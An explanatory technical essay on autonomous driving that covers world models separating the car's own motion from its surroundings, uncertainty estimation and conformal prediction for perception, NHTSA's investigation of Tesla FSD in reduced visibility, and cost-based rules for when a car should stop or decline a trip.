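A car has sensors for its speed, acceleration and rate of turn, so a model does not have to learn the car's motion from pixels. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan et al., 2025) uses a simple physical model for the car and a neural network for its surroundings. The network receives the car's acceleration and rate of turn instead of its control commands. The policy chooses a target state for the car, and an ordinary controller works out the steering and throttle needed to reach it.

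They compared this with DreamerV3, a newer unsplit model. The table shows how often each reached its destination:

| Test | Split model | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated roundabout | 70% | 53% |
| Simulated T-junction | 88% | 91% |
| Recorded traffic from Pittsburgh | 77% | 79% |
| Left turn in CARLA, using camera images | 94% | 91% |

In ordinary driving, the split made a clear difference only at the roundabout. A simple rule-based driver scored 93 per cent on the Pittsburgh traffic, beating both learned models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rule-based driver receiving exact positions, while the learned models had to work from images.

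The split was more useful when the car changed. Li and colleagues scaled its mass and maximum steering angle to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their original values. DreamerV3 got much worse in most of these settings. The split model was stable when the mass changed, but it also struggled when the car could not steer as sharply. Adjusting the commands cannot fully fix that, because no command can make the car turn more tightly than its wheels allow. Training the policy on imagined drives with a smaller maximum steering angle helped, since the policy could learn to choose different paths. Some of the stability probably came from the controller, which corrects errors as they appear, rather than the split.

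All these models rule out some connections in advance, and they disagree about which:

| Model | The car's next state depends on | The surroundings' next state depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and colleagues | *x*, *z* and *u* | *z* |
| Iso-Dream | *x* and *u* | *z* |
| Iso-Dream++ | *x* and *u* | *z*, and *x* when the gate is open |
| Li and colleagues | *x* and *u* | *z* and *x* |

Only the formula from Dietterich and colleagues lets the surroundings directly affect the car's motion, as when water reduces the tyres' grip. Li and colleagues' model could adapt to a slippery road only by updating the car's physical parameters after the grip had changed. Their network also has no input for the horn or indicators, which can influence other drivers without changing the car's motion.

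### Predicting how other drivers react

By 2026, large video models could generate realistic driving scenes, and researchers were asking whether the traffic in them reacts to the ego vehicle. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a separate module for other road users. Given 13 video frames and a proposed path for the ego vehicle, the module predicts the positions and velocities of up to 16 of them over the next 4.8 seconds. A video generator adapted from Cosmos3, a large general-purpose model, then uses these predictions to produce the scene. The module learns from recorded tracks as well as from the video.

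When the ego vehicle followed its recorded path, the other vehicles stayed closer to their recorded positions in ReactDrive's videos than in Cosmos3's. ReactDrive's average error was 9.6 per cent lower on the Waymo Open Dataset and 25.5 per cent lower on the nuPlan dataset.

No recording shows how drivers would have reacted if the ego vehicle had taken a different path, so Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of videos in which it changed lane, sped up, slowed down or stopped. People preferred the other road users' reactions in ReactDrive's video in 598 of 623 comparisons (96.0 per cent). That figure pools five rival models, though, and the weakest had nearly twice Cosmos3's error on the Waymo data. People can also judge only whether a reaction looks plausible, and a driver who brakes to give way looks plausible even where most real drivers would keep going.

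The rate of apparent collisions in the videos with altered paths has a similar weakness. On the Waymo data, it fell from 0.47 per cent with Cosmos3 to 0.26 per cent with ReactDrive, which could mean that the traffic is more realistic or that it gives way too readily. An accurate model should sometimes show a crash when the ego vehicle cuts into a gap that is too small.

ReactDrive's module also predicts a single set of movements for each proposed path. If six in ten drivers would give way, one prediction cannot represent both outcomes, and a planner that relies on it may not leave room for the four who would not.

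Wang and colleagues then trained a planner on real driving data plus generated video and tested it on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark. The planner scored 85.1 with ReactDrive's video and 83.8 with the same amount of video from Cosmos3. Real data alone also gave 83.8, so Cosmos3's video did not improve the overall score. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 97.8 to 98.4. These gains are modest but useful, though they are not direct evidence that the planner learned to anticipate reactions, because the traffic in NAVSIM does not react to the planner.

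*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to account for the motion of the ego vehicle and its camera, which Iso-Dream had to learn from images. Its model generates ordinary video together with a simple overhead diagram of the road and vehicles. The diagram covers a square about 69 metres across, at 480 pixels a side, so everything stationary shifts by about 69 pixels if the ego vehicle drives 10 metres straight ahead. The system shifts and rotates its latest diagram to match the planned path, which shows how the scene would look if nothing else moved. The network then predicts what will happen, including the movement of other vehicles.

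This made the generated video follow the requested path more closely, with an average error about 35 per cent lower than that of a similar model without the diagram. Seo and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare how other vehicles behaved in the two models' videos when the ego vehicle departed from its recorded path. In 375 judgements, participants preferred BirdDreams 57 per cent of the time and the other model 24 per cent, with the rest tied. Participants noted a missing reaction in BirdDreams' video in 11 per cent of comparisons, against 19 per cent for the other model.

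The 57 per cent is not comparable with ReactDrive's 96 per cent, because Seo and colleagues allowed ties and tested against one closely related rival with the same road map. This made their comparison harder and more informative. Their model can also produce different reactions from the same starting point. In one example, the same ego path led to a collision in one video and none in another.

### What would have happened if the car had braked?

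After a crash, investigators may want to know whether braking earlier would have prevented it. This is a counterfactual question about a drive that has already happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers often confuse this kind of question with a forecast.

Let *h* be the video up to the moment of decision, *f* the recording of what followed, and *u′* the alternative action. A world model normally gives the first of these, while the investigators need the second:

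*p(future | h, u′)*

*p(future under u′ | h, f)*

Suppose a red car pulled out of a side street just after the moment of decision. The earlier video may contain no sign of it, so the model may well generate an empty junction. That could be a reasonable forecast, but it is wrong for the investigators, who know the car was there.

Nobody can film the same real drive twice with different actions, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator. They built 186 cases from 72 starting set-ups and ran each case three times: as it originally happened, with the car taking a different action, and with that new action but without the key event. They then compared a model's video with the last two runs. A score of 1 means it matched the run with the event, and 0 means it matched the run without it.

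Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31, so their videos were closer to a world in which the event never happened. Zhang and colleagues then took the recorded continuation, estimated the distance to each visible surface, and redrew the scene from where the camera would have been. Without retraining, the world models filled in the areas the recording did not show, and their scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

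The researchers' own checks exposed a flaw in the score. When they inserted evidence from a different drive with a similar event, the scores were still 0.62 and 0.64, although a separate measure showed that the pictures matched much less closely. The models had also learned from real video, so they may have done worse on CARLA's computer graphics.

The method itself separates the ego vehicle's motion from its surroundings, changing only the motion and keeping everything else exactly as recorded. This is reasonable for the one second the test covers, since other drivers need about that long to respond. Over a longer period, it fails for anyone the car can influence. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down would keep walking in the edited video.

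### Can driving logs reveal the split?

Ordinary driving logs are generally not enough to show what a car can affect, because drivers choose their actions in response to things the model may not see. Suppose a log contains 1,000 stretches of road under dark clouds, and rain starts on 200 of them. The drivers, who can see the sky better than the camera can, slow down on 150 of the 200 stretches where rain follows and on 80 of the 800 that stay dry. Rain then follows 65 per cent of the time when the driver slows down and about 6 per cent of the time when the driver does not.

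Because of this, the search that Dietterich and colleagues propose would treat rain as dependent on the car's speed and leave it out of the exogenous part. Giving the model better data about the sky would help, but developers can rarely be sure they have recorded everything the driver noticed.

A real influence can also be missing from the logs. If careful drivers never edge out in front of fast traffic, the data contain no examples of how that traffic responds, so the dependency gate cannot learn the influence. The made-up commands in Iso-Dream++ change how the network responds to a command but add no evidence about how people respond, so they do not solve this problem.

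Iso-Dream++ learned by trying actions in a simulator, which avoids some of this problem, while ReactDrive and BirdDreams learned from recorded driving. The network that Tang and colleagues examined overestimated the ego vehicle's influence on other drivers, and ReactDrive's module may do the same because it uses the ego vehicle's whole planned path to predict them. The module's low error on recorded paths cannot rule this out.

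Developers can establish some of what the car does and does not control without learning it from data. Sensors and physics identify the car's own motion, and developers already know that driving does not cause rain. Measuring how other people respond to the car is harder, and requires the car's actions to vary for reasons unrelated to the traffic. An operator could randomly vary harmless choices, such as how early a car indicates, and record what other drivers do.

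### Separate parts or one large model?

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a large enough model could learn these distinctions without anyone building them in. They removed only the module for other road users from ReactDrive. The error in other vehicles' positions rose from 1.03 to 1.14, the same as Cosmos3's, and the rate of apparent collisions during lane changes rose from 0.48 to 0.90 per cent. Individual frames had slightly better picture quality without the module, so a developer judging by appearance alone might have chosen the worse model of traffic.

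This still does not prove that separation caused the improvement, because the module also learned from recorded tracks of other vehicles, which the version without it did not use. BirdDreams similarly learned from labelled overhead diagrams. A fairer test would give an unsplit model the same labels and check whether the difference remains. Both systems also depend on large pretrained video models, so their success supports combining the two approaches as much as replacing one with the other.

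Making a model larger will not by itself correct for a misleading log. A larger model trained on the rain example would learn the false connection more precisely, whereas a model with a fixed rule that speed does not affect rain could not learn it at all. Building in such rules makes sense where engineers are sure of them, but a wrong rule can also lead to poor driving decisions. For example, Iso-Dream++ without its gate stayed behind slower traffic that would have let it in.

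## How does the car measure what it does not know?

A neural network gives an answer for every image, even one unlike anything in its training data, such as a dark traffic signal. The planner has to decide how far to trust that answer, so engineers add an uncertainty score that should rise when the answer is likely to be wrong. The score is easy to produce but hard to check, because the most dangerous cases are often missing from the test data too.

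### Calibration

Many perception networks attach a probability to each answer, such as 95 per cent for "the lane ahead is clear". These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right:

*P(answer is correct | reported confidence is c) = c, for every c*

Suppose engineers check 1,000 answers against the truth:

| Reported confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
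|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The network's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, is 6.5 percentage points. The network is most overconfident when it reports the highest confidence, which is when a planner is least likely to leave extra room.

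Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With two possible answers, a constant of 1.7 turns 95 per cent into 85 per cent, which is right for this network. It also turns 80 per cent into 69 per cent, which is too low. Engineers pick the constant that fits best overall and accept some error at each confidence level.

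A network can be well calibrated without being useful. If the lane is clear in 70 per cent of images, a network that always reports a 70 per cent chance of a clear lane is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a clear lane from a blocked one. A calibration result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A network calibrated on dry roads in daylight may be badly overconfident in fog.

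### Ensembles and single-network estimates

An ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that engineers train for the same task from different random starting points. All five process the same image, and the spread of their answers serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. On the street with the parked truck, they might give these estimates:

| Question | Five estimates | Average | Standard deviation |
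|---|---|---|---|
| Will the oncoming driver give way? | 58%, 61%, 60%, 62%, 59% | 60% | 1 point |
| Does the junction have a traffic signal? | 95%, 20%, 70%, 5%, 60% | 50% | 33 points |

For a yes-or-no question, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

*p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p*

Here *p* is one network's estimate and *p̄* is the average. The first part is the uncertainty in each network's own estimate, and the second is the disagreement between networks. The averages are similar for both questions. For the oncoming driver, disagreement contributes only 0.0002 of the 0.24 total, so more training data would hardly help. For the signal, it contributes 0.109 of the 0.25 total, or 44 per cent, which shows a gap in what the networks have learned.

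Using five networks instead of one requires five times the training and five times the computing in the car. If each network takes 20 milliseconds and the car runs them one after another, the result takes 100 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 metres in that time. Running the networks side by side avoids the extra delay but needs more hardware.

Other methods need only one trained network. Monte Carlo dropout runs it many times on the same input, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) uses a method called SCOD, which analyses the network once after training and stores a compressed record of how its outputs on the training data depend on its weights. In the car, SCOD compares each new input with that record and produces an uncertainty score. The score is high if the answer depends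 heavily on aspects of the network that the training data did little to determine.

Networks in an ensemble can also give the same wrong answer, because they usually learn from the same data. If no training image contained an unlit signal, they might all output "no signal" with 95 per cent confidence.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the training data. One common design works like this:

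1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record its internal description of each one, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers.
2. They summarise where these descriptions cluster.
3. In the car, the detector measures how far each new description lies from the nearest cluster.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

This adds little computing. Its output is a measure of unfamiliarity, though, which is different from the probability of a mistake.

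A car that checks its operational design domain (ODD) still needs an out-of-distribution detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it, and the network may not have learned that sign because few training images contained it. The network can also fail to learn a European sign because the training settings that gave the best overall score happened to leave it out. A car can meet either of these European signs while its position and the weather are entirely within its ODD.

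Hodge and colleagues also describe how inputs drift away from the training data. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs *p(x)* changes but the right answer for each input, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. For example, a network trained only on daytime images should still label a pedestrian at night as a pedestrian. The shift can come from fog thicker than the designers expected, a loose mounting that makes a camera vibrate, or training data that leaves out scenes too dangerous or expensive to collect.

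False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 99 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary images. Only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine, and at ten images a second the car would get about six false alarms a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row has limited benefit, because consecutive images are nearly identical and tend to cause the same false alarms.

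### Predicting mistakes before they happen

A lorry painted with an unusual mural is unfamiliar but harmless if the car still keeps its distance. Misbehaviour monitors try to predict driving failures, such as leaving the road, rather than detect unfamiliar scenes.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), by Stocco, Tonella and colleagues, describes SelfOracle, an early system for predicting when a self-driving car will fail. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. After training on ordinary driving, the autoencoder makes larger errors when it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the errors on ordinary scenes and uses it to set a threshold, based on the rate of false alarms the designers will accept. It also tracks how the error changes over time. In simulated driving with conditions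 such as added fog and rain, it predicted 77 per cent of failures, up to six seconds ahead.

SelfOracle uses no information from inside the network that steers the car. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether that network's own uncertainty predicts failures better. They measured uncertainty with ensembles and with Monte Carlo dropout, and compared both methods with SelfOracle and with a monitor based on which parts of the image the network attends to. Both did better than the two older monitors. The ensembles detected most failures several seconds ahead with no false alarms, even with fairly few networks.

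That is a strong result for ensembles, but the task was simple. One network steered a simulated car around a track, and failure mostly meant leaving the lane. On a city street, a car can also fail while staying in its lane, for example by driving into floodwater.

### Conformal prediction

Uncertainty scores from different methods have no common unit. A planner needs a bound it can use directly, such as "the other car will be within two metres of this point". Conformal prediction calculates such a bound from past prediction errors, and it works with any network.

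Suppose engineers want an error bound that fails at most 5 per cent of the time. They take 99 predictions on data not used in training, measure the error of each, and use the 95th smallest error as the bound. If that is 1.8 metres, the car draws a circle of radius 1.8 metres around its next prediction.

The argument needs only counting. Together with the new error, which nobody has seen yet, there are 100 errors. If the new one is equally likely to take any place in the order, it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, and then it cannot exceed the bound. For *n* past errors and a permitted miss rate *α*, engineers use the error at position

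*k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up*

With 19 errors and a 5 per cent miss rate, *k* is 19, so the bound is the largest of the 19. With fewer than 19 errors, no finite bound has this guarantee.

The 95 per cent is also an average over many sets of calibration data. A single set of only 99 errors could easily give a miss rate of 3 or 7 per cent instead of 5.

A fixed radius is larger than necessary on an empty road and may be too small at a busy junction. Engineers can instead divide each error by an uncertainty score, such as one from an ensemble, and take the 95th smallest ratio. The radius for a new prediction is that ratio times its score, so if the ratio is 0.6, a score of 2 gives 1.2 metres and a score of 5 gives 3 metres. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score gives wide circles to the wrong predictions.

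In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) put such circles into a motion planner, which has to keep the vehicle out of them. A plan covers many moments, and a miss at any of them could cause a crash. A simple way to keep the total miss rate below 5 per cent over ten moments is to allow 0.5 per cent at each. That requires at least 199 calibration recordings instead of 19 and makes the circles larger.

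### Why driving breaks the guarantee

The counting argument assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. A new error from a rainstorm will probably be near the top of the list if engineers collected the other 99 in dry weather. Successive errors on one drive are also related, since a car that misjudges a cyclist now will probably misjudge the same cyclist a tenth of a second later.

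Adding rain to the calibration data doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose it rains during 10 per cent of driving, and the bound fails 30 per cent of the time in rain and 2.2 per cent of the time otherwise. The overall miss rate is still about 5 per cent, as guaranteed, but the bound is too unreliable to depend on in rain.

The ego vehicle's own behaviour can also break the assumption. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the vehicle's choices do not change how people nearby move. If the vehicle edges out more boldly than the cars in the calibration data did, other drivers will react in ways that the recorded errors do not cover.

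Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted miss rate after every prediction:

*αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)*

*missₜ* is 1 if the bound just failed and 0 if it held, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.05 and *γ* at 0.01, each failure lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.0095, which widens the next bound, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, so the long-run miss rate settles at one in twenty, however conditions change. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues used this rule for planning among moving people and vehicles in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2023).

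This restores the average success rate over a long drive, but it gives no guarantee for any single moment. A car could meet its target with 95 successes on a quiet road followed by five failures in a row at a junction, where a collision is most likely.

The car must also be able to check each prediction soon after making it. It can do this for the oncoming car, because its sensors will measure where that car went. It cannot measure the depth of the brown water without driving in, so the method cannot correct its depth estimate.

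### Widening the safety margin without the right answers

ATOM-CBF is an attempt to manage without them. It builds on control barrier functions, which override a planner's command when the command would bring the vehicle too close to danger. Yun and Azizan enlarge the margin as the perception network's uncertainty grows:

1. They collect sensor readings from familiar conditions, with the correct answer for each.
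2. They discard readings whose uncertainty score is unusually high or low.
3. For each remaining reading, they divide the network's error by its uncertainty score and keep the largest ratio.
4. In use, they multiply that ratio by the current score to get the margin.

If the largest ratio is 0.2, a familiar reading with a score of 1 gets a margin of 0.2, and a strange one with a score of 10 gets a margin of 2.

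They tested this on a simulated F1Tenth, a racing car at one-tenth scale. A network estimated the distance and direction to one stationary obstacle from lidar readings. It had trained only on circles with a radius of up to half a metre, and the test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. Each safety filter made 1,000 runs:

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Hit the obstacle |
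|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with no allowance for error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was better than SCOD at detecting unfamiliar readings. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar reading, it scored the unfamiliar one higher 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for SCOD. But its scores rose so sharply on unfamiliar shapes that the margin became very large, and the car got stuck in two runs out of three. A developer who chose between the methods by detection score would still have picked the ensemble.

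SCOD's margins contained the true distance only 21 per cent of the time and the true direction 54 per cent. They were far from reliable limits on the error, but they happened to make the car cautious enough for these obstacles. SCOD's success also depended on discarding outliers in the second step. When Yun and Azizan kept the outliers, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96 to 28 per cent.

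A second simulation used a four-legged robot with a camera. Its network was trained on clear scenes with a ball, then tested on a cube in washed-out images that imitated dense fog. With the ordinary filter, the robot hit the cube in 97 of 100 runs. With either version of ATOM-CBF, it never hit the cube. The robot had no destination in this test, so standing still would have counted as a success. With no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

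All of this involved a single stationary obstacle. Yun and Azizan say the method's safety depends on the uncertainty score rising when a reading is unfamiliar, since the margin stays small if the score stays low.

### Answering without a picture

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Such a model could in principle report that fog has hidden the road. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these models can detect when an image is degraded. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 video frames and about 20,500 questions on perception, prediction, planning and behaviour. The paper tests 12 models on clean images, on images with 15 kinds of degradation, such as fog, blur and camera failure, and on questions with no image.

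The models often gave plausible answers to questions about badly damaged or missing pictures by relying on the wording of the question and general knowledge of roads. If most cars in a test are driving straight ahead, a model can do well under standard scoring by answering "straight ahead" every time. Some models acknowledged the damage when the question mentioned it, so part of the problem was that other questions did not.

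Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this test, so its scores are out of date, but the method is still useful. Developers can remove the images and see whether the model's answers change. If they barely change, the model's confidence on the original images means little.

Vision-language-action models output a driving path directly. Developers can sample ten paths for the same scene and measure how far apart they are. If half go left around an obstacle and half go right, the model has learned that both are possible. If all ten go straight through the brown water, their agreement shows only that the training data contained few reasons to do anything else. Developers can address this more directly by training the model on damaged images with "cannot tell" or "stop" as the correct response, but this works only for the kinds of damage they include.

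### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras were performing poorly and warn the driver. NHTSA, the American regulator, is now investigating whether that software works.

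NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the suspected defect as a failure to detect such a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

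In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Software can't warn about a vehicle it has missed, so a useful warning has to be based on detecting the fog or glare. At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 106 metres to stop. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 60 metres away, an alert at that point leaves too little room to stop.

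Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025 Tesla said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which vehicles had the updated system.

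NHTSA then issued a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, dated 2 July 2026. The agency asked which conditions FSD cannot recognise, how long FSD takes to recognise the others, and how many correct and false alarms the detection software produced in testing. The answers would show whether the software failed to detect the poor visibility or detected it at a level below the alert threshold. Better training data might fix the first problem, while a lower threshold could fix the second but would cause more false alarms.

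In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the reasons behind a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and for any studies of the effect on safety. Designers may have good reason to soften an alert that goes off too often, but a driver who has come to trust the car can easily miss a quiet yellow message.

Tesla's public statements may have added to that trust. The letter lists 15 examples, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". But Tesla told the agency that it states in its owner's manual and other material that the vehicle is not autonomous and that drivers must remain vigilant, according to KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*.

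Outsiders cannot check most of Tesla's technical case. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argued that publishing the marked parts of its first response would help competitors and let "nefarious actors" smear its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of a later response, so no public version exists. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on crash data, alerts and false alarms.

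The evidence shows that the warnings sometimes failed, but it is much too thin to show how often. Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles do not give a crash rate. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### What an independent check can catch

The hardest failure to detect is a model that is confident and wrong, because every measure that comes from the model itself may look normal. A check with a separate source of information has a better chance. Suppose a camera network puts the car ahead at 46 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and radar puts it at 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the difference is

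*√(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.1 metres*

The six-metre disagreement is nearly three times that, and a gap that large would happen by chance less than once in 200 measurements. The car can conclude that at least one sensor is probably wrong, or that the two are measuring different objects.

Sensors of the same kind give much weaker protection than sensors of different kinds. Suppose each of two cameras misses a stopped car 0.1 per cent of the time in clear air and 50 per cent of the time in dense fog, and dense fog is present 1 per cent of the time. Each camera then misses about 0.6 per cent of stopped cars. Because fog affects both cameras at once, both miss the same car about once in 400 times, compared with about once in 28,000 if their failures were unrelated. Replacing one camera with a radar that has the same overall miss rate but is unaffected by fog would reduce the rate of shared misses to about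 one in 28,000.

Tesla gave up this kind of check when it removed radar. One document it gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a vision-only system and has asked for the emails, tests and reports behind it. The title suggests that radar was useful, but the contents are not public. Radar also has weaknesses. It often detects harmless metal objects such as signs and drain covers, and braking for all of them would also be dangerous.

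The car can also compare what its sensors detect with a map. On the street with the power cut, if the map shows a traffic signal at the junction but the camera network detects none, the car could treat the junction as an all-way stop. The map would not help with a temporary signal that workers put up that morning. Comparing sources also would not reveal the depth of the brown water if the camera and the lidar both registered only a flat surface.

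Even when a check detects a disagreement between two sources, it may not show which is right. If radar detects something large and stationary while the camera shows an open road, the object could be a stalled lorry hidden by glare or a sign above the carriageway, and the car has to choose a speed before it knows which.

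## When should the car decline to continue?

When a car's radar and camera disagree, either driving on or braking hard could cause a crash. The car can choose between them by comparing how likely each is to cause a crash and how severe that crash would be.

### The reject option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to answer. Say a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a refusal costs *c*. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should refuse when

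*1 − p > c*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a penalty of 0.2 for refusing to choose. The system answers only if one of them has a probability above 80 per cent. It doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 88 per cent from one of 96 per cent, because it answers in both cases.

For a car, let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of declining. *C* includes the delay and any danger that the stop itself creates. Continuing costs *pH* on average, so the car should decline when

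*pH > C*, or equivalently *p > C/H*

If harm costs 1,000 units, the threshold depends on where the car would stop:

| Place to stop | Cost of stopping | Decline if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| At the kerb | 1 | 0.1% |
| In a freeway lane | 50 | 5% |

If continuing has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, its expected loss is 10. The car should stop if it can reach the kerb, but keep going if it could stop only in a freeway lane.

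A fixed threshold of 1 per cent would be wrong in both places. Near the kerb, with a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, the car would drive on at an average cost of 5 when stopping would have cost 1. On the freeway, with a 2 per cent chance of harm, it would stop at a cost of 50 when driving on would have cost 20 on average. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the refusal cost as *c(x)*, which can differ for each input *x*.

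A fixed limit on an uncertainty score has a further problem, because the score is usually not a probability of harm.

The rule also depends on the probability being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. Low thresholds are especially hard to check, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that a risk is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless trials in a row, compared with about 60 for a risk below 5 per cent.

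### When waiting brings new information

Chow's rule compares answering now with refusing now, but a car can often wait and decide later. Waiting is worthwhile if the car is likely to learn something in the meantime.

On the street with the parked truck, the brown water lies beside the truck in the oncoming car's lane. If the ego vehicle waits, it may see that car drive through the water. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the water is deep enough to cause harm, and that the penalty is 1,000 for the harm, 5 for a detour and 1 for waiting half a minute. Driving in now has an average penalty of 100. If the other car is certain to reveal the depth, waiting has an average penalty of 1.5, which is 1 for the wait plus a 10 per cent chance of needing the detour. Waiting is then much better than taking the detour at once, which has a penalty of 5.

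The oncoming car might instead turn off before it reaches the water. If *q* is the probability that it does reveal the depth, waiting costs

*1 + 0.5q + 5(1 − q) = 6 − 4.5q*

This is below 5 when *q* is above about 22 per cent. With no other traffic in sight, the car should take the detour immediately, because another hundred images of the same brown surface would add almost no information.

### From slowing down to stopping

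Engineers can arrange a car's responses as a ladder, from the mildest to the strongest. On this street it might look like this:

| Response | What the car does | Its main limit here |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Approaches the truck at 20 km/h | The water looks the same at any speed |
| Choose a cautious manoeuvre | Stays behind the truck, or takes another street | Other streets may be flooded too |
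| Wait | Lets the oncoming car cross the water first | That car may turn off |
| Ask | Asks a remote assistant whether the truck is parked | The assistant cannot see the depth either |
| Hand over | At Level 3, asks the person in the driver's seat to drive | A robotaxi has nobody in that seat |
| Stop | Pulls in at the kerb and ends the trip | The passenger has not arrived |

The car doesn't have to try these in order. At the dark signal, it needs only a cautious manoeuvre, which is to treat the junction as an all-way stop.

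For each mild response, the car also needs a condition for switching to a stronger one. Otherwise it could slow down for floodwater and then drive into it, as the Waymo in San Antonio did.

### Refusing a trip or an instruction

Declining usually carries the smallest penalty before the car sets off. If the penalty for refusing a trip is 2 units, the car should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds 0.2 per cent. It can accept a much higher chance of meeting a flood, because it can turn back from most floods. If a route has a 5 per cent chance of flooding, and one flood in 100 would catch the car where it cannot safely turn back or stop, the risk of harm is 0.05 per cent and the car can accept the trip. If the route uses a fast road with nowhere to turn, and one flood in ten would trap the car, the risk is 0.5 per cent and the car should refuse.

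A passenger may tell the car to drive on because the water is only a puddle. That statement is evidence, since the passenger may know the street. Imagine that passengers call the water shallow in 95 per cent of cases where it is shallow, and in 30 per cent of cases where it is deep, because they are mistaken or in a hurry. The chance that it is deep then falls from 10 per cent to

*0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4 per cent*

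If a detour is available with a penalty of 5, the threshold is 0.5 per cent, so the car should still refuse to continue. The passenger's willingness to take the risk isn't enough to justify continuing, because doing so could also harm other passengers or rescuers.

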